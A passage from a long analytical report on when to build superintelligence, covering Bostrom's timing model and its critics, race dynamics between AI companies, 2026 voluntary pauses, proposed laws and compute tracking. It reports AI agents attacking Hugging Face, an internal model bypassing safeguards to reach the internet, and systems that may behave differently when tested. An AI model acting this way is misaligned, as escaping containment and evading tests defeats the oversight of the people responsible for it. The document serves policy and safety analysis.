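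Roughly 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, more than eight times the background risk in Ord's figures. If a superintelligence could end ordinary mortality, and if only people alive today mattered, another year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the launch risk by at least about 0.8 percentage points. That is about ten times the reduction needed if preventing extinction were the only benefit counted.

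*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out this view in detail. Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of about 1,400 years. A failed one would kill everybody at once. If x is the chance of failure, building it now instead of never raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

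This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence could add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice between now and never also leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom therefore lets the launch risk start at p₀ and fall at a steady rate s as safety research advances. If m₀ is people's yearly risk of death before AI and m₁ is the risk afterwards, the launch date that gives people alive today the most years of life is

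t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is zero or negative, launching at once is best. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, rising to a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%.

Very fast and very slow progress in reducing the danger both favour an early launch in this model. If research removes 90% of the danger each year, people don't need to wait long. If it removes almost none, they gain little by waiting, and many of them die in the meantime. With no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk.

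Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by discounting future years by 3% a year, supposing that life after AI is twice as good, and allowing for people's reluctance to gamble the life they have for a much longer one. The table shows the best waiting times if the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each column keeps the changes in the columns before it.

| Initial risk | Basic model | With discounting | With better lives | With caution about gambles |
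|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

The waits look moderate, but the danger that remains after them still looks high. In the last column, when the risk starts at 50%, launching at the best time still carries about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

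If only existential risk is counted, the delay rule in the previous section favours waiting about 30 years, until the launch risk is below 1%. This calculation uses the same 20% initial risk and the same yearly progress, with Ord's higher background figure. The difference between eight months and 30 years comes entirely from what each calculation counts as a loss, not from how dangerous AI is or how fast research can make it safer.

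Bostrom's short waits also depend heavily on how he models death. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant risk of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, about three times the actual death rate of 0.8%. At 2.5%, 22% of people would die during a ten-year wait, compared with about 8% at the actual rate. Most people are young enough to have a good chance of surviving a decade's delay. Using 0.8% in his formula lengthens the best wait in the 20% case from eight months to almost eleven years. This somewhat overstates the correction, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the best wait would still be years rather than months.

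### A pause near the end

The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers build a system that could become a superintelligence and before they release it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with their work. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that.

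Under these assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In many cases, he finds it is even worth developing AI faster than planned to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

The strategy assumes the burst of progress will come, and it is dangerous if that assumption is wrong. A developer that has hurried towards a superintelligence would then have a system it can't make safe, perhaps with rivals only months behind. The Claude agents' success in correcting known faults in small models is some reason to expect such a burst, but a superintelligence might have faults that nobody knows how to measure.

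Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model, so that developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests are deliberately crude. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test, so it would pass three in a row about half the time. A system with a 10% risk would do so 73% of the time, so a developer can't learn much from a few passes about which of the two it has. Real tests could be better, or worse if the system can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently.

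People would also disagree about the best launch date. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill can't wait ten years for a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait much longer at little risk. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch. His argument depends on whether the worst off would receive the treatments. If only rich people could afford them, the poor would face the same danger as everyone else but get little of the benefit.

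Bostrom does not treat his results as a policy recommendation. He leaves out future generations and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push research into secret military programmes, or last forever. He adds that treatments for ageing developed without a superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, a fifty-year delay would harm existing people less than a ten-year delay does now.

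### Objections to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's paper leaving out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work made the case for their importance widely known, and he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. Häggström calls the paper's stated limits a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will take as advice. Häggström worries in particular that the paper will encourage Anthropic's Dario Amodei to move faster.

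Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people alive today want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

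The surgery comparison is weakest on who consents and who is harmed. Patients choose their own operations, and their children survive if one fails, whereas a failed superintelligence would kill people who had opposed building it and prevent later generations from being born.

Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another commenter said that the choice of moral view determines the conclusion in advance, and that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

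In the most useful criticism, a commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. The wait was at least four years in every case Bostrom had considered. Even a modest concern for future people therefore makes his short delays much longer.

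Other commenters criticised the list of outcomes. Bostrom compares long life with sudden death, but one commenter feared that a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. This would be worse than death for many people. Adding it to the model would favour waiting if more time made it less likely, but could favour speed if the delay let a dictator catch up.

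In the basic model, a year of safety progress lowers the starting risk, and the formula then gives a wait that is exactly one year shorter. A commenter therefore seems mistaken in suggesting that people who follow the model would put off the launch forever because each year they would find that they should wait another three. Endless delay is a danger only if progress stops or people keep changing their minds. Bostrom mentions the second possibility and compares it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

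In his replies on the same page, Bostrom said he would not defend concern for existing people alone as the correct moral view, or as the one he would endorse overall. He thinks it deserves a place among several views, and that studying them one at a time is normal in philosophy. He added that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He also said the 97% figure only shows when life expectancy goes up, not that such a risk is acceptable.

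These replies reasonably defend the paper's method, but they don't fully answer Häggström, who holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the interests of future generations to later work that might come too late. But Bostrom agreed with his critics more than the argument might suggest. He wrote that if there were another way to make people safe from both ordinary death and the collapse of civilisation, even concern for existing people alone would favour developing AI much more slowly and cautiously.

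### Growth and the risk of extinction

In 2024, the economist Charles Jones published a model of the same trade-off in terms of income. In the model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner has to decide how long to run it. Bostrom, summarizing earlier research, notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

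A worked example of this kind of model shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. The planner should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another 1% risk of extinction. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the planner should stop after 40 years, when the total risk has reached 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%.

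Economists can't easily tell which of these assumptions is right for incomes far above today's. But the second seems closer to how most people think about extinction, since few would accept a one-in-three chance of it to become 55 times richer. Jones found that a much greater total risk is worth taking if AI also lowers mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra money. In both his model and Bostrom's, the strongest case for taking a large risk therefore comes from longer lives, not from wealth.

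Leopold Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about growth in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), a paper he later developed with Philip Trammell. According to Bostrom's summary, Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it has the technology to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Richer societies tend to spend a larger share of their income on protecting life. Faster growth could therefore shorten the dangerous period and make long-run survival more likely, even if it raises the risk for a while.

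Suppose a danger carries a 0.1% risk each year and lasts until the world is four times as rich. At 2% growth this takes 69 years, and the total risk is 6.7%. At 4% growth it takes 35 years, and the total risk is 3.4%. Faster growth reduces the total only if the danger is a state risk, meaning one that grows with the time people spend exposed to it. If the danger comes from the inventions themselves, people face the same inventions at either speed, and faster growth may leave them less time to prepare.

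AI could supply the faster growth, but building it carries its own step risk. In this example, doubling the growth rate with AI would lower the total risk only if that step risk were below about 3.4%. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports faster growth in general much better than it supports growth from a technology that might itself cause the catastrophe.

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom also summarises, leaves out income and weighs the background risk against the launch risk. It leads to essentially the same delay rule as the one above. This is probably the most useful of these models for somebody who cares only about avoiding catastrophe, because it doesn't require them to put a value on wealth or on very long lives. But it requires a figure for how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

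### What experts expect

Experts disagree widely about the launch risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites two older surveys. In one, from 2014, experts gave a mean chance of 18% that machines able to do most human jobs would cause an existential catastrophe. In the other, from 2016, the median answer for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a mean and the second is a median. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

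In late 2023, AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. In one version of the main question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%. In another version, they estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is only one way of reaching the first, so it can't be more likely. The higher figure suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled estimate and that the wording influenced them.

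Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who worry about AI may have been either more or less willing to answer than the others. The respondents are experts in building AI, which doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting its effects on society. They also answered before the agents of 2026 existed.

These surveys don't measure net risk, because they cover the catastrophes AI might cause but not those it might prevent. Someone who thinks AI adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and removes 15 should consider it a safeguard, while someone who thinks it adds 2 and removes 0.5 should consider it a threat. Yet a survey would record the first person as more pessimistic. The AI Impacts survey came closer to measuring net risk by asking about good and bad outcomes together, and 68% of respondents thought good ones were more likely. But a good outcome could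 mean cheaper goods and better medicine, so this doesn't show whether they expected AI to lower the risk of catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is more helpful because the same people assessed AI and other dangers. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead) debated for months and could win prizes for good arguments and accurate short-term forecasts. The table shows their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

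| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |

The debates did little to narrow the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts. Superforecasters have a better record on questions that resolve quickly, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, and the experts may have known more about the technology.

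The superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times lower than Ord's. Their question covered a shorter period and counted only near-total extinction, while Ord also counts permanent collapse, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. They may have given more weight to how hard it is to kill everyone. A virus would have to reach isolated islands, remote villages and crews at sea, and the survivors of a nuclear war could still farm in parts of the southern hemisphere.

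The evidence for a low background risk is firm only for natural dangers. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, their chance of lasting that long would be about 2 in a billion. At Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000, it would be 82%. This reasoning doesn't apply to engineered viruses or nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century or don't exist yet.

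A low background risk makes AI look worse only if the estimate of AI risk stays high. The superforecasters gave low estimates for AI as well as for most other risks. If the background risk is the 0.62% left after subtracting AI from their total, an AI that removed all of it would offset its own added risk after about 48 years, much sooner than with Ord's figures. If the background risk is only the sum of nuclear war and engineered pathogens, it would take about 350 years. These times are rough because medians don't add up exactly, but they show that the break-even time depends on the ratio of the two risks rather than the size of either one.

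The case against hurrying is strongest for people who accept Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI but agree with the superforecasters about nuclear war and engineered pathogens. Even if AI eliminated both of those dangers, the protection would take almost 10,000 years to offset the launch risk. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by a thousandth of a percentage point.

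## Why competing companies rarely stop alone

Even when a delay would make everyone safer, a competing company that pauses pays the full cost of its pause but gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose each of five companies could pause at a cost of $10 billion, and each pause would spare the world $100 billion in expected harm. If a company and its owners would suffer 4% of that harm, pausing alone spares them $4 billion in harm, for a net loss of $6 billion. If all five pause, each avoids $20 billion in harm and comes out $10 billion ahead. But a company that continues while the other four pause comes out $16 billion ahead, because it benefits from their pauses without paying for its own.

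Social scientists call this a social dilemma. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development has this structure, which would explain why companies speed up while leading researchers warn of disaster. The paper also reviews how people have escaped such dilemmas. Elinor Ostrom found that communities can look after shared resources if the group is small, its boundaries are clear, and members can monitor one another and punish cheats. Game theorists have shown that cooperation can also last between patient players who meet repeatedly and can see what the others do.

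Dasdan thinks AI development doesn't meet these conditions. That may be too pessimistic about companies within one country, since only a handful can afford to train a frontier model. But they can't easily observe each other's work, and a race that ends with a superintelligence doesn't repeat.

The dilemma is worse if a rival would soon build whatever the cautious company declined to build. Stopping would then hardly lower the risk, so even an executive who expects to die in the catastrophe may see little point in stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a similar reason for Anthropic's existence, arguing that staying out of AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

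### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2013 by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

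A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose company A is 0.2 ahead of company B in capability, both know it, and e is 0.5. If both choose full safety, A wins, there is no disaster, and the result is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. But B can do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. It then overtakes A and gets a result worth almost 0.8, despite a 20% chance of disaster. A can foresee this, so it cuts its own safety, which gives B a reason to cut further.

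The companies stop cutting safety when A's level falls to 0.4. B could still win by going just below 0.2, but that would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A therefore wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. Both companies are much worse off than they would have been with full safety, and neither could have prevented this by being careful alone.

In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without falling behind is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling A's lead to 0.4 would let it choose 80% safety. With the original lead of 0.2, raising e to 1 would cut its safety to 20%.

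Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about who is ahead can also increase it. The table shows the chance of disaster in their model when teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and the leader takes as much care as it can without losing its lead.

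| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the danger here because the top two are usually closer together in a larger field. Knowing where teams stand also increases it, because those that know they are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut corners. Teams without this information take the same moderate level of care whether the race is close or not.

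The percentages mean little outside the model, because it makes strong assumptions. Only one team can win, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. The teams choose once and can't make agreements. Real companies can change course after a scare, and some safety work helps them sell products, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. They also don't know how much a given precaution improves safety.

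The result about information applies only to information about each team's capability, which AI companies already advertise through benchmark scores. Information about rivals' precautions could have the opposite effect, because a company is more likely to hold back if it can see that the others are doing so.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Companies could also end up building something dangerous without any rivalry, as Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, the action happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. That person will tend to be the one who most overestimates its value.

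Suppose a project is too dangerous to build, and each developer able to build it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty, even if none of them is reckless or greedy.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer to the group. If the five developers went ahead only when at least three agreed, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 0.9%. But if any one of them could veto a project, the most pessimistic developer would decide and could block something valuable.

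The calculation assumes that developers' errors are independent. AI companies read the same research and hire from one another, so they may all be right or wrong together, in which case counting developers exaggerates the curse. But people who think the work is too dangerous may leave. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If worried employees leave, the average opinion inside a company becomes more optimistic even though nobody has learned anything new.

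### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic still promised to spend any lead on safety. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes an appendix to the policy that requires the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The delay lasts until the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead. This is very close to what the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*, and it offers the least protection when the race is closest.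 In the essay's hypothetical scenario, Anthropic keeps this promise with a two-month lead, loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day, and under that pressure probably tries the cheapest technical fixes before it stops any training.

OpenAI then stopped some work on its own. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it again delayed training its most powerful models, because an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

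These pauses cost money. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, says the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing what standards its rivals were using. The pauses are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever stops while others continue. But they followed incidents on OpenAI's own computers, which could have exposed it to lawsuits or new laws. A company worried only about a future superintelligence wouldn't have that private reason to stop. OpenAI also soon returned to the race with GPT-6.2 Astra.

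In September, Amodei tried to turn such decisions into a common policy. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances. Finally, their governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

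Anthropic committed on its own to only one part of the plan, letting outside evaluators check its work. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this doesn't slow the company down, and that every part of the plan that would slow it down depended on others. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

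One obstacle was competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce or when to release products, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. A court could view a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to train models more slowly in much the same way. Amodei therefore asked governments for limited exemptions to allow cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

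OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could collectively agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year, but no such agreement followed. Companies were still releasing new models through the autumn of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was on the market by early December. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that leading companies had kept releasing advanced models despite their own calls to slow down.

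### The delay of 30 November

Anthropic went further on 30 November, this time without waiting for its rivals. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

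According to UA.News, Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It was training sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

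Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one, and Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

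A fourteen-day wait does little to slow Anthropic's researchers, because they can keep using the previous model during it. If the new model would make them 1.5 times as fast as the old one, the wait sets them back by less than five days. If it would make them three times as fast, the setback is about nine days. The setback grows with the size of the jump between models, so the wait slows research more when people would most want it to.

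Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, makes the best case that the delay meant little. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post says that in October Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, in the filing for its stock market listing. The shares were listed on 19 November and rose by about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay, although the post acknowledges that purchases by index funds may explain some of the rise.

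The filing shows that the delay was not new, but because a false statement to investors can lead to legal penalties, the author believes that Anthropic really did move the date. The rise in the share price is also a little encouraging. If investors don't punish a six-week delay, short pauses may cost companies less than their executives fear. The rise doesn't show how investors would react to a year-long delay, though.

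Shareholders could make longer pauses harder. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its listing, the largest in history. The columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, compares the company to Facebook, which kept talking about its mission after its 2012 listing while it found harmful new ways to keep users scrolling.

Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may surpass human abilities, and letting developers raise the limit as safety methods improved. According to UA.News, a company would have to show it can handle the risks of one level before moving to the next, and the first test would be whether people can monitor and understand what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman also wanted shared safety standards, so that careful companies wouldn't lose to careless ones.

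A limit like this needs a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Two models that predict text equally well can also differ greatly in what they can do after further training or with more time to reason. The statement doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

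Amodei is more hopeful about how one company can influence the rest, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it also pushes its rivals to build more capable models. TheZvi adds that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Good practices seem to spread this way when companies give up little by adopting them, which is not true of a long pause.

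### What a law can change

A law can remove the advantage of being careless. In the example of companies A and B, suppose the government requires both to take at least 50% safety. B can no longer win by going below that level, so A can use its lead of 0.2 to take 70% safety. This is more than the law requires, and more than the 40% A would take without the law.

The benefit could disappear if a close rival were not bound by the law. Suppose a foreign company is 0.3 behind A and thinks that A's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Without the law, A could win with 30% safety. The law makes A take at least 50%, so the foreign company can win with just under 20%, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%. If the foreign company is at least 0.5 behind, it can't catch A at the legal minimum, even with no safety at all. A national law can therefore safely be stricter when the companies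 outside it are further behind. Amodei believes the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and TheZvi thinks it allows for more.

In June 2026 Amodei had already called for compulsory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November essay proposes that a US federal law do at least five things:

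- make companies assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and publicly report serious incidents
- have government agencies or licensed auditors test models, with a regulator able to ban the release of a dangerous one
- give independent evaluators the access of an employee
- limit how far AI can build its own successors without people
- slow the development of the most powerful models, preferably by forbidding companies to train or release models above set levels of ability without suitable safeguards.

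The limit on self-improvement would start with a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If the model made research 1.5 times as fast, the wait would set a company back by 20 to 30 days, several times the setback from Anthropic's voluntary wait. A company could also accept the required wait more easily, because its American competitors would face the same one.

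Such rules need inspectors who can tell whether a company is following them. TheZvi doubts that the law could define a risk report that a determined company couldn't manipulate. He says Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and keeps a separate policy that really guides its decisions. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, since somebody has to decide whether an experiment is safety research or capabilities research, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

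The main national agreement in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was not legally binding. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditors could help companies trust one another, but a signatory that fell behind could legally abandon its promises.

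States have gone further. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers frontier models. These laws reach every company that does business in two very large markets, so they work partly as national rules. They mostly require openness and don't set a pace for development. Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, while some politicians want it to replace state laws. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even when they follow the rules.

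The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the EU's AI Act, by up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. American companies that sell in Europe have to comply, but they could keep a model out of Europe and still use it for research at home.

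Whether a company must report an incident under the Act can depend on how "serious incident" is defined. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report, involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers may be part of the reason.

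Passing a law also takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, and Congress could easily spend that long debating one bill without passing it. Voluntary pauses can start within days, but competition weakens them the longer they last, so they are useful mainly as a stopgap until a law passes.

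### Whether such rules protect the leaders

Critics say the leading companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The charge has some economic logic, because if audits and reports cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. The critics gained another argument in October 2026, when somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of the company's chief lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state rules.

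The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with the critics. He thinks companies that capture regulators usually do so slowly and in private, whereas the AI debate is public, and its audience is already wary of the industry. Some of Amodei's proposals would also be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Stricter state laws and full liability would cost Anthropic a good deal, and a legal pause between models would slow the leader at least as much as its followers.

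Lawmakers can reduce the danger by exempting smaller developers. In 2023, OpenAI proposed letting companies and open-source projects build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. This would spare most start-ups, but not a new company trying to compete with the leaders at the frontier. Such a company would probably already need billions of dollars for chips, so the cost of an audit would matter less to it than the risk that officials could delay or refuse its licence.

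Keeping new companies out might even reduce the chance of a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that a race between two teams is often safer than one between five. But fewer companies would then control a very powerful technology, and Altman and Brockman see competition as a protection against concentrated power. A government that limits the number of developers would therefore need much stronger oversight of the rest, since neither customers nor rivals could easily restrain them.

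## Why the computing hardware is hard to track

A government that limits AI training must be able to find anyone who ignores the limit. It can't easily do this by following ideas, data or code, because people can copy these without leaving a trace. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power, so most plans to limit AI begin with them. Compute is also fairly easy to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that a limit on operations can take effect before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of finished models may miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

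### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make the leading chips that Nvidia, Google and AMD design. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip working. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

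Because so few factories make chips, Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. A cheaper way of making chips without giant factories would change this, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

China is trying to build its own supply chain, so far with limited success. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on which countries have AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. Export controls therefore seem to hold Chinese production back, but they also give China a strong reason to build factories that foreign governments can't influence, which would make new chips harder to track in the long run.

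Most finished chips go to a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By country, 72% of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The US government could locate most of the world's AI hardware by asking five American companies for their records. The rest is harder to track, and although it is a minority, the total is very large and growing fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

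### Chips already sold

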